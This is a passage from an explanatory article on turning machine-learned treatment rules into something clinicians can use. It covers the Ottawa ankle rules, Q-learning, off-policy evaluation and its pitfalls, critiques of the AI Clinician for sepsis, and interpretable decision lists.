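# Making machine-learned treatment rules usable by clinicians: readable rules, decision support tools and the evidence on safe use

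## Treatment rules learned from data, and what a clinician needs from one

A treatment rule is a function that takes a patient's characteristics and returns a recommended treatment. Clinical guidelines contain many such rules. *Evaluation of clinical utility in emulated clinical trials* (Hruza, Sjölander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the guideline for people exposed to rabies: a lick on intact skin calls for no treatment, a minor scratch for immediate vaccination, and a bite for vaccination together with immunoglobulin. Statistical and machine-learning methods can also learn treatment rules from clinical trials or the health records of past patients. A learned rule may combine dozens of measurements and revise its recommendation every few hours. Clinicians cannot remember such a rule as they can the rabies guideline, and often cannot read it, so they have trouble telling when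 it is wrong for a particular patient.

The Ottawa ankle rules, which doctors use to decide whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray, show that a short rule can be useful. They are for choosing a test rather than a treatment, but they have the same form as a treatment rule. An adult with pain around the ankle needs an X-ray only if there is tenderness at the back edge or tip of the inner or outer ankle bone, or if the patient could not bear weight right after the injury and still cannot take four steps in the emergency department.

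These short rules also came from data. *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993) started from 20 candidate predictors and refined the rules by recursive partitioning, a method that repeatedly splits patients into groups with more and fewer fractures. Among 453 new patients, the refined rules caught all 50 fractures in the ankle zone. *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994) found that ankle X-rays fell by 28% at a hospital where emergency physicians adopted the rules and rose by 2% at a comparison hospital. It reports no missed fractures. Later results have been less uniform. *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022) pooled 15 studies of 8,560 adults and found that the rules caught 91% of fractures, compared with 97% to 99% in earlier reviews. Three studies whose results differed from the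 rest seem to account for the drop.

Even a rule this short is hard to remember in full. In a survey cited by Kharel, Zadro and colleagues (2023) in *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries*, 89% of emergency physicians thought the Ottawa rules were easy to remember. Brehaut, Stiell and colleagues (2004), in *Memory for and Use of the Ottawa Ankle Rules*, tested 261 Canadian emergency physicians. About 90% reported using the rules always or most of the time, but only 31% could pick out all five components from a list without adding a false one. In Riyadh, 71 of the 74 physicians whom Alharbi and Al Musaad (2026) surveyed for *Management of Ankle Sprains in Urgent Care* knew of the rules, but only 42 of them picked tenderness of the outer ankle bone as a criterion, and only 24 picked the inner one.

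In 2025 Kalitmouttou and colleagues published OVISS, a study of a learned rule for when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in patients with septic shock. *ABC'S of AI* reports that they used data from more than 14,000 patients and projected that the odds of death would have been 19% lower if their model had guided the timing. No doctor could recite the model from memory, and its benefit is a projection about patients whom doctors had already treated in their own way, whereas the Ottawa investigators counted fractures and X-rays as they happened.

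### From estimated outcomes to a rule

Take a single decision first. Write $X$ for what the clinician knows about the patient, $A$ for the treatment, and $Y$ for the outcome, scaled so that larger is better. From past patients an analyst estimates the average outcome of people with characteristics $x$ who received treatment $a$:

$$Q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y \mid X=x,\ A=a\,\right].$$

The rule follows in one step. For each patient, choose the action with the highest expected outcome:

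$$d(x)=\arg\max_{a}\, Q(x,a).$$

With two options, treat or do not treat, only the sign of $Q(x,1)-Q(x,0)$ matters. The value of a rule $d$ is $V(d)=\mathbb{E}[Y(d)]$, the average outcome expected if the rule assigned treatment to everyone in a population. Here $Y(d)$ is the outcome a patient would have under the treatment that $d$ assigns, whether or not the patient received it.

Many illnesses call for more than one decision. Mahar, McGuinness and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of studies using observational data*, describe the prevention of graft-versus-host disease after a stem-cell transplant. The doctor first chooses a standard or an experimental preventive drug and, if the disease still appears, chooses a second treatment based on how the patient has done so far. A dynamic treatment regime is a sequence of treatment rules, one for each point where treatment can change.

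Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, uses its own terms for the same things. The state is a summary of the patient's condition at one moment, the action is the treatment, the reward is a number that scores the result, and a policy is a treatment rule applied repeatedly as the state changes. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used data from 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data included 47 features per patient at four-hour intervals. At each interval there were 25 possible actions, which combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward came only at the end and was positive if the patient survived and negative if not. The AI Clinician,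 the best-known system of this kind, also recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis.

Mahar and colleagues explain that a sequence of rules can't be learned properly from a single regression of the final outcome on everything that came before, because the first treatment works partly by changing the patient's later condition, and a regression that holds that condition fixed removes that part of the effect. Q-learning avoids the problem by taking the decisions one at a time, starting from the last. Suppose there are two decisions, with the data in the order $L_1, A_1, L_2, A_2, Y$, where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are measurements taken just before treatments $A_1$ and $A_2$, and $Y$ is the final outcome.

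1. Fit a model $Q_2$ of the final outcome $Y$ given $L_1$, $A_1$, $L_2$ and $A_2$. The second-stage rule picks the $A_2$ with the highest predicted outcome.
2. Replace each patient's outcome with $V_2=\max_{a_2} Q_2(L_1,A_1,L_2,a_2)$, the outcome to expect if the second decision had been the best one.
3. Fit a model $Q_1$ of $V_2$ given only $L_1$ and $A_1$. The first-stage rule picks the $A_1$ with the highest prediction.

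The first decision thus gets credit for the state in which it leaves the patient, assuming that the second decision will be a good one. Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, apply this method to 500 simulated patients. Their second-stage regression estimates the benefit of treatment as $479.88-1.54\,L_2$, which is positive when $L_2<312$, so the rule is to treat those patients. The first-stage rule is "treat if $L_1<204$". One patient had $L_2=331$, received the second treatment although the rule would have withheld it, and ended with an outcome of 898. The first-stage regression replaces 898 with 725, the model's prediction without the second treatment. A supposedly optimal choice can therefore lower the figure, which Wang and Tom attribute to chance variation between patients and to a regression of the wrong form. The second cause is hard to avoid because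 taking a maximum at one stage bends the function that the analyst must fit at the stage before, so a straight line fits it poorly.

Both of these rules are short because each regression models the benefit of treatment as a linear function of one measurement. More flexible models can capture nonlinear relationships, but choosing the treatment with the best predicted outcome then produces a rule that can't be stated briefly. Decision lists and policy trees are meant to combine flexible estimation with a short rule by restricting the search to rules that can be written as a few if-then statements or a shallow tree.

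### Why an accurate prediction does not settle the treatment

Most scores and calculators in medicine predict outcomes. *Framework for the impact analysis and implementation of Clinical Prediction Rules (CPRs)* separates assistive rules, which calculate a probability and leave the decision open, from directive rules, which recommend an action. Choosing the best treatment for patients with characteristics $x$ requires estimating how they would fare under each option. A risk model estimates only how they will fare under the care they usually get, so a rule that treats whoever is at highest risk may not choose the best option for them.

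A simulation by Hruza and colleagues shows the difference between predicting an outcome and choosing a treatment. The simulated patients have two characteristics and three possible treatments. The first characteristic, which is either present or absent, lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 50 percentage points whatever the treatment. The second is a score between 0 and 1 that raises the risk under treatment 1, makes no difference under treatment 2 and lowers the risk under treatment 3. The first characteristic is very useful for predicting outcomes, but the choice of treatment depends only on the score, because the first characteristic changes the risk equally under all three treatments.

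Predicting fractures was enough for the Ottawa rules because an ankle X-ray has almost no benefit when a fracture is very unlikely. The benefit of a drug rarely follows risk so closely. The patient at highest risk may be too ill to benefit, or may be at risk from something the drug does not affect.

Hruza and colleagues add that a rule should beat the care patients already receive. They define clinical utility as $\mathbb{E}[Y(d)]-\mathbb{E}[Y]$, the value of the rule minus the average outcome under existing practice. The best rule an analyst can build from recorded data may still do worse than doctors who use information missing from the record.

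### Estimating the value of a rule that nobody has followed

The regressions that produce a rule also produce an estimate of its value. For Wang and Tom's simulated patients, this estimate is 1,114, compared with an average observed outcome of 999. It may be too high, because it comes from the same models that chose the rule, and picking the treatment with the best predicted outcome favours treatments whose benefits the models overestimate. In an extreme case, Gottesman and colleagues' model gave the learned policy a value of 70 on a scale where a policy under which every patient survived would score about 50. Using a Korean registry of stroke patients, Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, found that estimates of improvement taken directly from learned Q-functions were 5 to 131 times larger than those from a separate evaluation step.

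Off-policy evaluation means estimating a rule's value from records of patients whose doctors treated them in other ways. The most transparent method is reweighting. For a single decision, keep the patients whose actual treatment happens to match the rule and weight each by how unusual that treatment was:

$$\hat V(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_i=d(X_i)\}}{\hat p(A_i\mid X_i)}\,Y_i .$$

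Here $\hat p(A_i\mid X_i)$ is the estimated probability that a patient like $i$ receives the treatment that $i$ received. If doctors give the recommended drug to one in four such patients, each one who got it stands in for four. Over a series of decisions the weights multiply. Patient $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{\pi_b(a_{it}\mid s_{it})},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of action $a_{it}$ in state $s_{it}$ under the new policy and $\pi_b$ the probability under the doctors' behaviour.

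That multiplication reduces the amount of usable data. If doctors choose the recommended action half the time and a stay involves 13 decisions, the average in the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues, only about one patient in 8,000 would match a fixed policy from start to finish. Analysts measure the loss with the effective sample size, roughly the number of recorded patients who inform the estimate. The usual formula is $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, which equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single patient has all the weight. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) describes it as the number of balanced observations whose plain average would be as variable as the weighted one.

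Published effective sample sizes are often very small. Rhee's was 0.21% of 44,894 patients, or about 94. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a policy learned by a neural network had an effective sample size of 1.0 in a test group of 500, because one patient held 499.9 of the 500 units of weight. Gottesman and colleagues instead counted the patients with any weight and found 25 out of 3,855. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action left only 167 patients with any weight. The patients who keep some weight are also unrepresentative. The 25 had stays of 3.7 intervals on average, and under one reweighting method, a policy of never giving fluids or blood-pressure drugs scored best because the patients who matched it had not been very ill.

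Other estimators model the outcomes instead of reweighting them, or do both. Their estimates vary less, but they rely on the model where there are few matching patients. All these estimators depend on two assumptions about the data.

One assumption is that the record contains every confounder, meaning every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave a drug to patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded frailty, the drug will look harmful. A trial that randomises patients afresh at each decision meets this assumption by design, though such trials are expensive. With health records, no statistical test can confirm the assumption, so analysts have to rely on clinical knowledge to justify it. They can still estimate how much a missing factor could change the result. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes sensitivity analysis,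 in which the analyst assumes a limit on the influence of unrecorded factors and obtains a range of possible values instead of a single number. The E-value is a related measure. In the example in *ABC’S of AI*, an E-value of 1.46 means that an unrecorded factor could explain the result away if it were tied to both treatment and outcome by a risk ratio of 1.46 each.

A high E-value does not rule out every kind of confounding. Rhee's policy for choosing clot-preventing drugs after a stroke appeared to beat physicians by 0.0101 on the outcome scale (p = 0.0002), with an E-value above 18. But facts known at admission explained about 70% of the variation in the outcome, disability at three months. When Rhee scored patients on how they did relative to what their admission data predicted, the advantage shrank to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. This correction may also remove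 some real treatment effect, so it works better as a stress test than as a final answer. But Rhee estimates that loss at roughly a quarter of the effect, which is too little to explain the drop.

The other assumption, which statisticians call positivity, is that doctors tried each recommended action on similar patients. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the data contained almost no evidence against minimal treatment. A very small effective sample size is a sign of this problem.

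These conditions help explain why so few learned rules have reached patients. Mahar and colleagues reviewed 63 studies that estimated dynamic treatment regimes from observational data, and only 18 set out mainly to answer a clinical question. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, ranks off-policy estimates third of six rungs, below stress tests and prospective studies, and argues that a good score on historical data is no evidence that a policy will improve care. That is perhaps a little strong, since researchers can use a careful estimate to rule out bad policies and choose candidates for a trial, though it cannot replace the trial.

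### Reading a rule, getting a reason, checking the patient

If a rule's numerical results are not enough to justify trusting it, people have to inspect the rule itself. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy whose only available action was to put patients on a ventilator, and it recommended ventilation far more often than clinicians used it. The policy had identified patients who needed more care, but it could not recommend any other treatment. The excess disappeared when the team added fluids and blood-pressure drugs to the options. They found the fault by comparing the policy's recommendations with clinical practice, and they argue that experts cannot find such errors in a policy they cannot interpret.

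"Interpretable" has several meanings, and a rule or tool may fit one but not the others. A readable rule is short enough for a clinician to follow, check and apply without a computer. "Treat if $L_2<312$" is readable, but a clinician can't tell from it why the threshold is 312.

A recommendation may instead come with a reason, such as a list of the measurements that counted most towards it. Software can attach a reason even to the output of a model that nobody can read, but that reason may not be the true one. Zhao warns that when an explanation is produced after the fact, its plausibility is not evidence that it reflects how the model reached its output.

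A clinician also needs to be able to check a recommendation against the patient. A doctor may see that the blood pressure behind the advice came from a badly fitted cuff, or that the patient has a condition missing from the record. This check matters most where the data are weakest, because the clinician may know what the record leaves out. To make it, the clinician needs to see which facts the recommendation rests on. The check can still go wrong, even with a readable rule. When the Ottawa investigators compared physicians' interpretations of the original ankle rule in 116 patients, agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

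A readable rule still needs evidence that it works. McGinn, Guyatt and colleagues (2000) advised clinicians to check how developers derived a decision rule, whether it stayed accurate in new patients and how well it predicts. They treated its effect on clinical behaviour as something to test separately. A learned treatment rule needs all of this evidence, as well as evidence that its recommendations lead to better outcomes than existing care.

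A decision support tool is software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice when they are making a decision. It may run a rule too complex to print, or fill in the patient's values in a readable one.

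## Why learned rules resist being written as guidance

Printing a learned rule is the obvious way to give it to clinicians. The AI Clinician is a good example of what goes wrong, because its rule is formally a table. Each row gives the doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for one kind of patient. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described the system in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* and later released the code.

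### Building the AI Clinician

The developers started from 17,083 intensive-care admissions for sepsis at one Boston teaching hospital. They used 80% of the admissions to learn the rule and 20% to choose among versions of it. For each patient, they took up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis and cut it into four-hour blocks. Each block held 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and treatment. If a block had several measurements of the same variable, they averaged them (as with heart rate) or added them up (as with urine output).

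An algorithm called k-means then sorted the blocks into 750 clusters with similar values, and each cluster became a state. If $x$ holds a patient's 48 values on a common scale and $\mu_k$ is the average of cluster $k$, the patient's state is the nearest cluster:

$$s(x)=\arg\min_{k}\ \lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2 .$$

The actions formed a 25-option grid like the one in the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues. Each treatment had five levels, one for no treatment and four that each covered a quarter of the doses doctors had used.

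Next the developers counted how often patients in state $s$ who received action $a$ moved to each other state, to discharge or to death. The counts gave the transition probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$. They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the rule could choose only treatments doctors had used fairly often. Survival at 90 days earned a reward of +100 and death a penalty of −100. The value of an action is then

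$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right],\qquad \gamma=0.99,$$

and the table's entry for $s$ is the action with the largest $Q$. As in the two-stage example of Q-learning, each decision gets credit for the state it leads to, but here the credit comes from a table of transitions instead of a regression.

The developers repeated the procedure with 500 different clusterings and kept the version whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit. They tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, where the estimated value was 84.5 for the learned rule and 56.9 for the clinicians' treatment. Under the rule, patients would generally have received less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave them. They would have received vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in practice.

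### A table nobody can look up

The 750 rows would fit in a booklet, but to find the right one, a clinician would have to convert 48 measurements to a common scale and compare them with 750 cluster averages. That takes 36,000 subtractions per patient every four hours. Software can do this instantly, so the arithmetic alone is only a reason to use a computer.

The inputs also interact, so how much a raised lactate matters depends on the other 47 values. Each row is a region enclosed by many boundaries, and the boundary between two neighbouring clusters depends on a weighted sum of all 48 variables. No single measurement determines a patient's row, so an if-then statement such as "lactate above 4" can't reproduce the grouping.

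The rows also have no clinical names. Doctors can recognise a patient who has "septic shock with failing kidneys" and debate the treatment with colleagues. State 517, by contrast, is a cluster of blocks of data that lie close together on average, and two patients in it may differ from the cluster's centre in different ways. The developers found that diagnoses and medical history varied somewhat between clusters, but these tendencies do not define the clusters.

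The clusters also depend partly on chance, because k-means starts from random positions and different starts can give different clusters. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, learned a sepsis policy from 100 clusters and repeated the work four times with new random starts. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%. These figures may not apply exactly to the AI Clinician, which has more clusters and was selected from 500 versions. Still, a guideline committee would struggle to defend a row that might not exist if the algorithm had started from different positions.

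Recommendations can also change abruptly. The method doesn't require neighbouring clusters to have similar doses, so a small change in heart rate could move a patient into another cluster and raise the recommended vasopressor dose from none to the top level. The rule also ignores how the patient reached their current state. A patient whose blood pressure has been falling for hours and one whose pressure is recovering get the same advice if their current blocks fall in the same cluster, although a doctor would usually treat them differently.

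### Close calls and rival rules

The AI Clinician's table lists one treatment for every state, however small that treatment's advantage in $Q$ over the next best. Guideline writers can call either treatment acceptable when two are nearly tied, which often lets them merge several groups of patients into one. The table has no entry for near-ties, so trivial differences in $Q$ lead to different instructions.

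Many of the margins are probably unreliable. The training data contain roughly 197,000 four-hour blocks, an average of about ten for each of the 18,750 combinations of 750 states and 25 actions. Doctors favour some treatments heavily, so many combinations have far fewer. Doctors' consistency may be part of the problem, because if they treat similar patients in similar ways, their records contain little information about the alternatives. In preliminary experiments, *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) found that adding clinicians' actions to a model barely improved its predictions of how severe a patient's sepsis would become, although treatment may still matter a great deal.

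Whole rules can also have similar estimated values. Drudi, Mollura and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, rebuilt the AI Clinician using 20,496 intensive-care stays and varied its input variables. On a scale from −100 to +100, the best version with all 48 variables had an estimated value of 90.4. The best version without laboratory results reached 91.1, and the best with only six variables describing the heart and breathing reached 97.3. Each figure is the best of 250 attempts, so all three are inflated, and the differences are too small to support a strong conclusion about which set of variables is best.

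Rules with such different inputs will presumably disagree about many patients, and their estimated values give little help in deciding which to print. A short rule might therefore do about as well as a long one, which is encouraging. But cutting the variables to six did not produce a short rule, because those six variables still fed into 750 unnamed clusters.

### A four-hour clock at the bedside

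Vasopressors act almost at once, and doctors change the infusion within minutes when a patient's blood pressure drops. A table that gives doses for four-hour blocks doesn't cover these changes.

The four-hour blocks can also distort what the rule learns. *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) describes how a patient's blood pressure may plummet and then recover after a doctor starts a vasopressor, all within one block. The summary then shows normal pressure alongside a vasopressor, so a rule could learn to give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is normal. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the developers agreed that four hours was "quite coarse" but defended it as an initial compromise between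 the available data and how quickly patients change.

Analysts can avoid mixing cause and effect within a block by pairing each treatment with measurements from the block before, but this can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose a patient's glucose spikes and a nurse raises the insulin a few minutes later, within the same block. The increase then appears to respond to the earlier, normal glucose, and the spike appears to follow the increase. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) measured this error in 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. The median delay between a high reading and an increase in insulin was 14 minutes. More than 70% of the paired readings and adjustments fell in the same block and so appeared in reverse order, and the share grew as the blocks got longer.

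To find out whether this harms treatment, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some animal studies. They used 18 virtual patients for training, six for tuning and six for testing. A program imitating a competent but imperfect clinician adjusted insulin at irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The team kept one copy of the resulting records with the original timing, treated every ten-minute step as a new decision in another, and averaged the data into two-hour or four-hour blocks in others. They trained three learning algorithms 50 times on each version, then used the resulting policies to treat the test patients at irregular intervals.

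Two of the three algorithms try to improve on the treatment in the records, and both clearly beat the simulated clinician with the original timing. When the data were averaged into four-hour blocks, all three did worse than the simulated clinician, and performance was up to 60% lower than with the original timing. The team could not have detected this by evaluating the policies retrospectively on the same averaged data, because the predicted results were 1.5 to 3 times better than those the policies achieved. Predictions from the records with the original timing were reasonably accurate.

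The 60% figure should not be applied to sepsis. The simulated clinician acted at random times, about an hour apart on average, so a four-hour block combined several decisions. Real doctors act in response to events, but the simulated clinician ignored the patient's condition. Frost and colleagues also left out methods that build a table of transitions, as the AI Clinician does. The problem of misleading evaluation is harder to dismiss, because 43 of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed had resampled their data in time and 45 relied on retrospective evaluation alone.

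Retrospective estimates may not help in choosing a better time step either. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) learned policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours from the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. On a scale where 100 means that everyone survives, the clinicians scored 94.1. With the more stable of two training methods, the 16 combinations of learning step and test step scored between 91.4 and 97.6, and all but one of the confidence intervals included the clinicians' score. Sun and Tang prefer steps of one or two hours, but these scores show only a slight advantage. The policies' doses still differed substantially from the clinicians', which Sun and Tang say may limit the policies' clinical usefulness.

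### The goal inside the reward

A printed table of doses would not show the goal the doses are meant to achieve. The AI Clinician's only goal is survival at 90 days, so a kidney injury that the patient survives carries no penalty. The discount factor $\gamma$ adds a preference that few clinicians would guess. Each four-hour step reduces the value of the final reward by 1%, so at the start of the record, survival is worth about 96 points if the record lasts five steps and 84 if it lasts 18. A later death also counts as slightly less bad than an early one.

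Jeter and colleagues objected that a reward based only on survival leaves out what doctors try to achieve hour by hour, such as adequate blood pressure and urine output. The developers replied that they had chosen it deliberately. Randomised trials had found no difference in deaths between blood-pressure targets, and treatments that improve short-term measurements can reduce long-term survival. This defence is reasonable, but a doctor who adjusts a drug to keep mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg is working towards a different immediate goal from the one the rule was trained on, and would not learn this from the dose in row 517.

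Changing the reward creates other problems. Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, point out that death is a rare and delayed signal, so it is hard to tell how any single dose affected the outcome. Intermediate rewards need a lot of expert input and can have unintended results. They instead rank policies learned from clinicians' decisions as optimal, suboptimal or nonoptimal, and fit a reward function to the ranking. This avoids writing the reward by hand, but the reward then comes from another model, which a clinician would also have to understand.

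### Hard to read, or wrong?

A rule with 48 inputs and unnamed states is hard to read, but its advice may be good. Badly timed data or an unsuitable reward can make any rule's advice bad, including a readable one's. The shortest possible sepsis policy, never to give fluids or vasopressors, is easy to read, but any intensive-care doctor would reject it.

Yet in the AI Clinician's own evaluation, this zero-drug policy scored higher than the clinicians' treatment in most of the 500 versions. Jeter and colleagues took this as a sign that the model or the evaluation method was faulty. Komorowski and colleagues replied that reweighting had biased the result towards healthier patients, as it had for the no-treatment policy of Gottesman and colleagues. They argued that this bias could not be favouring the learned rule in the same way, because the rule recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

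The explanation of the zero-drug score is right, but the defence of the learned rule is weaker, because recommending more vasopressor overall does not guarantee that the patients whose treatment matched the rule were typical. In Drudi and colleagues' rebuilt system, the best zero-drug result was 92.9, higher than the 90.4 for the full 48-variable model. Since the estimate ranks an obviously bad policy so highly, it is poor evidence for a policy that nobody can inspect.

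As further evidence, the developers had plotted deaths against the gap between actual and recommended doses. Deaths were least common when the gap was small and became more common as it widened in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same U-shaped pattern with a learned policy, but also with policies that recommended random doses or no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a large gap between the actual dose and almost any modest recommendation marks a very sick patient. In their reply, the developers acknowledged another weakness in the plot. It averaged the gap over a patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as having followed the rule.

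Jeter and colleagues also tried to recreate the system and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour stretch while their model recommended no treatment. This is weaker evidence against the AI Clinician itself, because they used one-hour blocks instead of four-hour ones and 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. The developers objected that the model was different and that a single patient proves little. Both objections are fair, but the example shows a kind of failure that an average score can hide.

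As evidence of safety, the developers reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 states, doctors had chosen it at most 5% of the time. The developers also ran simulated patients through the transition table and got a death rate of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. But the simulated patients received the clinicians' usual treatment, so the match is weak evidence of what would happen under treatments that clinicians seldom chose. The reply itself describes the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and calls for prospective testing.

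Faults like these are hard for clinicians to find in a rule they can't read. Gottesman and colleagues' learned policies tended to give minimal treatment to the sickest patients, and a learned policy for high blood pressure, described in a later section, also treats sicker patients less. A reviewer would immediately question the sentence "give the sickest patients the least treatment" in a guideline. In a table of clusters, the same advice may be spread across dozens of rows, none of which is labelled as severe.

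A list of the variables that most influence a learned rule does not show how the rule uses them. The AI Clinician's developers made such a list by fitting a separate model to predict when the rule would give each drug. Jeter and colleagues imagine a policy that copies doctors except that it withdraws treatment from patients with many other illnesses. The list for that policy would show that other illnesses matter, which sounds sensible, but would not show that treatment stops because of them. The developers defended the list as an overall summary and agreed that it could not explain advice for an individual patient. Even as a summary, it may not reassure doctors. In an experiment reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), several doctors thought that the variables listed beside the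 AI Clinician's advice were physiologically implausible.

Surprising advice can still be right. The AI Clinician recommended earlier vasopressors and less fluid than was common practice, and the developers' reply cites a randomised trial, published after their paper, in which early vasopressor treatment improved the control of shock. A reviewer who crossed out every unexpected row might discard the rule's most useful advice along with its errors.

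Reviewers therefore need to see why the model rates a recommendation highly. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) selected cases in which a learned sepsis model recommended unexpectedly aggressive treatment or predicted surprisingly good results. Clinicians compared each patient's simulated course under the model with the actual hospital course, which they could do without being able to read the policy itself. The review exposed a bias towards discharge and a tendency to recommend high vasopressor doses, which may have come from small samples. Some simulated patients went home without first being weaned off vasopressors, which is clinically implausible. The method is good at finding faults, but it covers only the selected cases, so finding none would not show that the rest of the policy is sound.

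### Decisions simple enough to learn from records

Some treatment decisions avoid most of these obstacles. In the scoping review by Mahar and colleagues, 12 of the 18 studies that aimed to inform clinical practice concerned HIV. A typical question was when to start antiretroviral drugs, given a patient's past CD4 counts, which measure the immune cells that HIV destroys. This decision involves one treatment and one main measurement, and the rule can be a single threshold. The 18 studies were also larger, with a median of 9,793 participants, compared with 2,604 in the studies that mainly developed methods.

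Mahar and colleagues conclude that current methods are most likely to work for short sequences of treatments and for questions about when to treat. They say the methods also need well-defined treatments, close collaboration between clinicians and analysts, and data plentiful and detailed enough to satisfy the assumptions about positivity and confounders. Practice must change slowly, because old records are a poor guide once new drugs have replaced the ones in them, as often happens in cancer. The review covers studies in PubMed up to October 2020 and describes what researchers attempted, so it cannot establish that the HIV rules improved care. HIV may dominate these studies partly because its researchers had built large international collaborations.

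Sepsis meets some of these conditions, because it is common and intensive-care units record a great deal about each patient. But the AI Clinician recommends one of 25 options every four hours, and its treatments are loosely defined. "Fluid" covers salt solutions, colloids and blood products, and "vasopressor" covers five drugs converted to a common dose. A doctor who found the right row and trusted it would still have to decide which fluid and which drug to give.

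## Learning a short rule for a single treatment decision

The AI Clinician's developers put no limit on the length of their rule, and no clinician can read the result. Analysts can avoid this by deciding beforehand what form a readable rule may take and searching only among rules of that form. If $\Pi$ is the set of permitted rules, for instance every rule that asks at most two yes-or-no questions, the learned rule is

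$$\hat d=\arg\max_{d\in\Pi}\hat V(d).$$

The estimated value $\hat V$ can still come from flexible models that use hundreds of variables. Only the rule itself has to be short.

An invented example shows how much a short rule can lose. Doctors must choose between drug A and drug B for 1,000 patients, who differ in age and kidney function.

| Group | Patients | Advantage of A over B (percentage points) | Good outcomes gained by giving A instead of B |
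|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, normal kidneys | 400 | +4 | +16 |
| Younger, impaired kidneys | 100 | −5 | −5 |
| Older, normal kidneys | 300 | −2 | −6 |
| Older, impaired kidneys | 200 | +2 | +4 |

Giving everyone A gains 9 good outcomes over giving everyone B. The best possible rule gains 20 over the same baseline by giving A only to younger patients with normal kidneys and older patients with impaired kidneys. A rule with a single question gains 11 if it asks about age (A for the younger, B for the older) and 10 if it asks about kidney function. The best one-question rule therefore gains nine fewer good outcomes than the best possible rule, a loss that the next section formally defines as the price of interpretability. The slightly longer rule "Give A if the patient is younger and has normal kidneys, otherwise give B" gains 16, which recovers much of that loss.

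### Decision lists

A decision list is a series of if-then statements that the clinician reads from the top until one applies. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites psychological studies which found that people understand such statements quickly when there are few conditions. The best rule in the example has three clauses: give A if the patient is younger with normal kidneys; otherwise give A if older with impaired kidneys; otherwise give B.

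*Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhang, Laber and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to learn such lists from trials or health records. Each condition compares one or two variables with thresholds, and the analyst sets a maximum number of clauses. For a single decision, the method has four steps.

1. Estimate the expected outcomes $\hat Q(x,a)$ with a flexible regression. Choosing the treatment with the highest estimate gives a flexible rule.
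2. Try every permitted condition $R$ with every treatment $a$ as the first clause, and let the flexible rule treat everyone who does not meet the condition. Keep the pair with the highest score.
3. Do the same for the next clause, among patients whom the earlier clauses do not cover.
4. Stop when a clause covers everyone who is left. If the list reaches its maximum length first, give all the remaining patients the single treatment that is best for them on average.

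The score in step 2 is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat Q\big(X_i,\,d_{R,a}(X_i)\big)+\zeta\,\frac{n_R}{n}+\eta\,(2-v_R),$$

where $d_{R,a}$ gives treatment $a$ to patients who meet condition $R$ and follows the flexible rule for everyone else. The number of patients who meet the condition is $n_R$, and the number of variables in it is $v_R$. The weight $\zeta$ favours clauses that cover many patients, and $\eta$ favours clauses with fewer variables. These two weights do the pruning during the search, because a clause that helps only a handful of patients loses to a broader or simpler one. Zhang and colleagues choose the weights by cross-validation: they learn lists from four-fifths of the patients, estimate the value of the lists in the remaining fifth, and keep the weights that do best.

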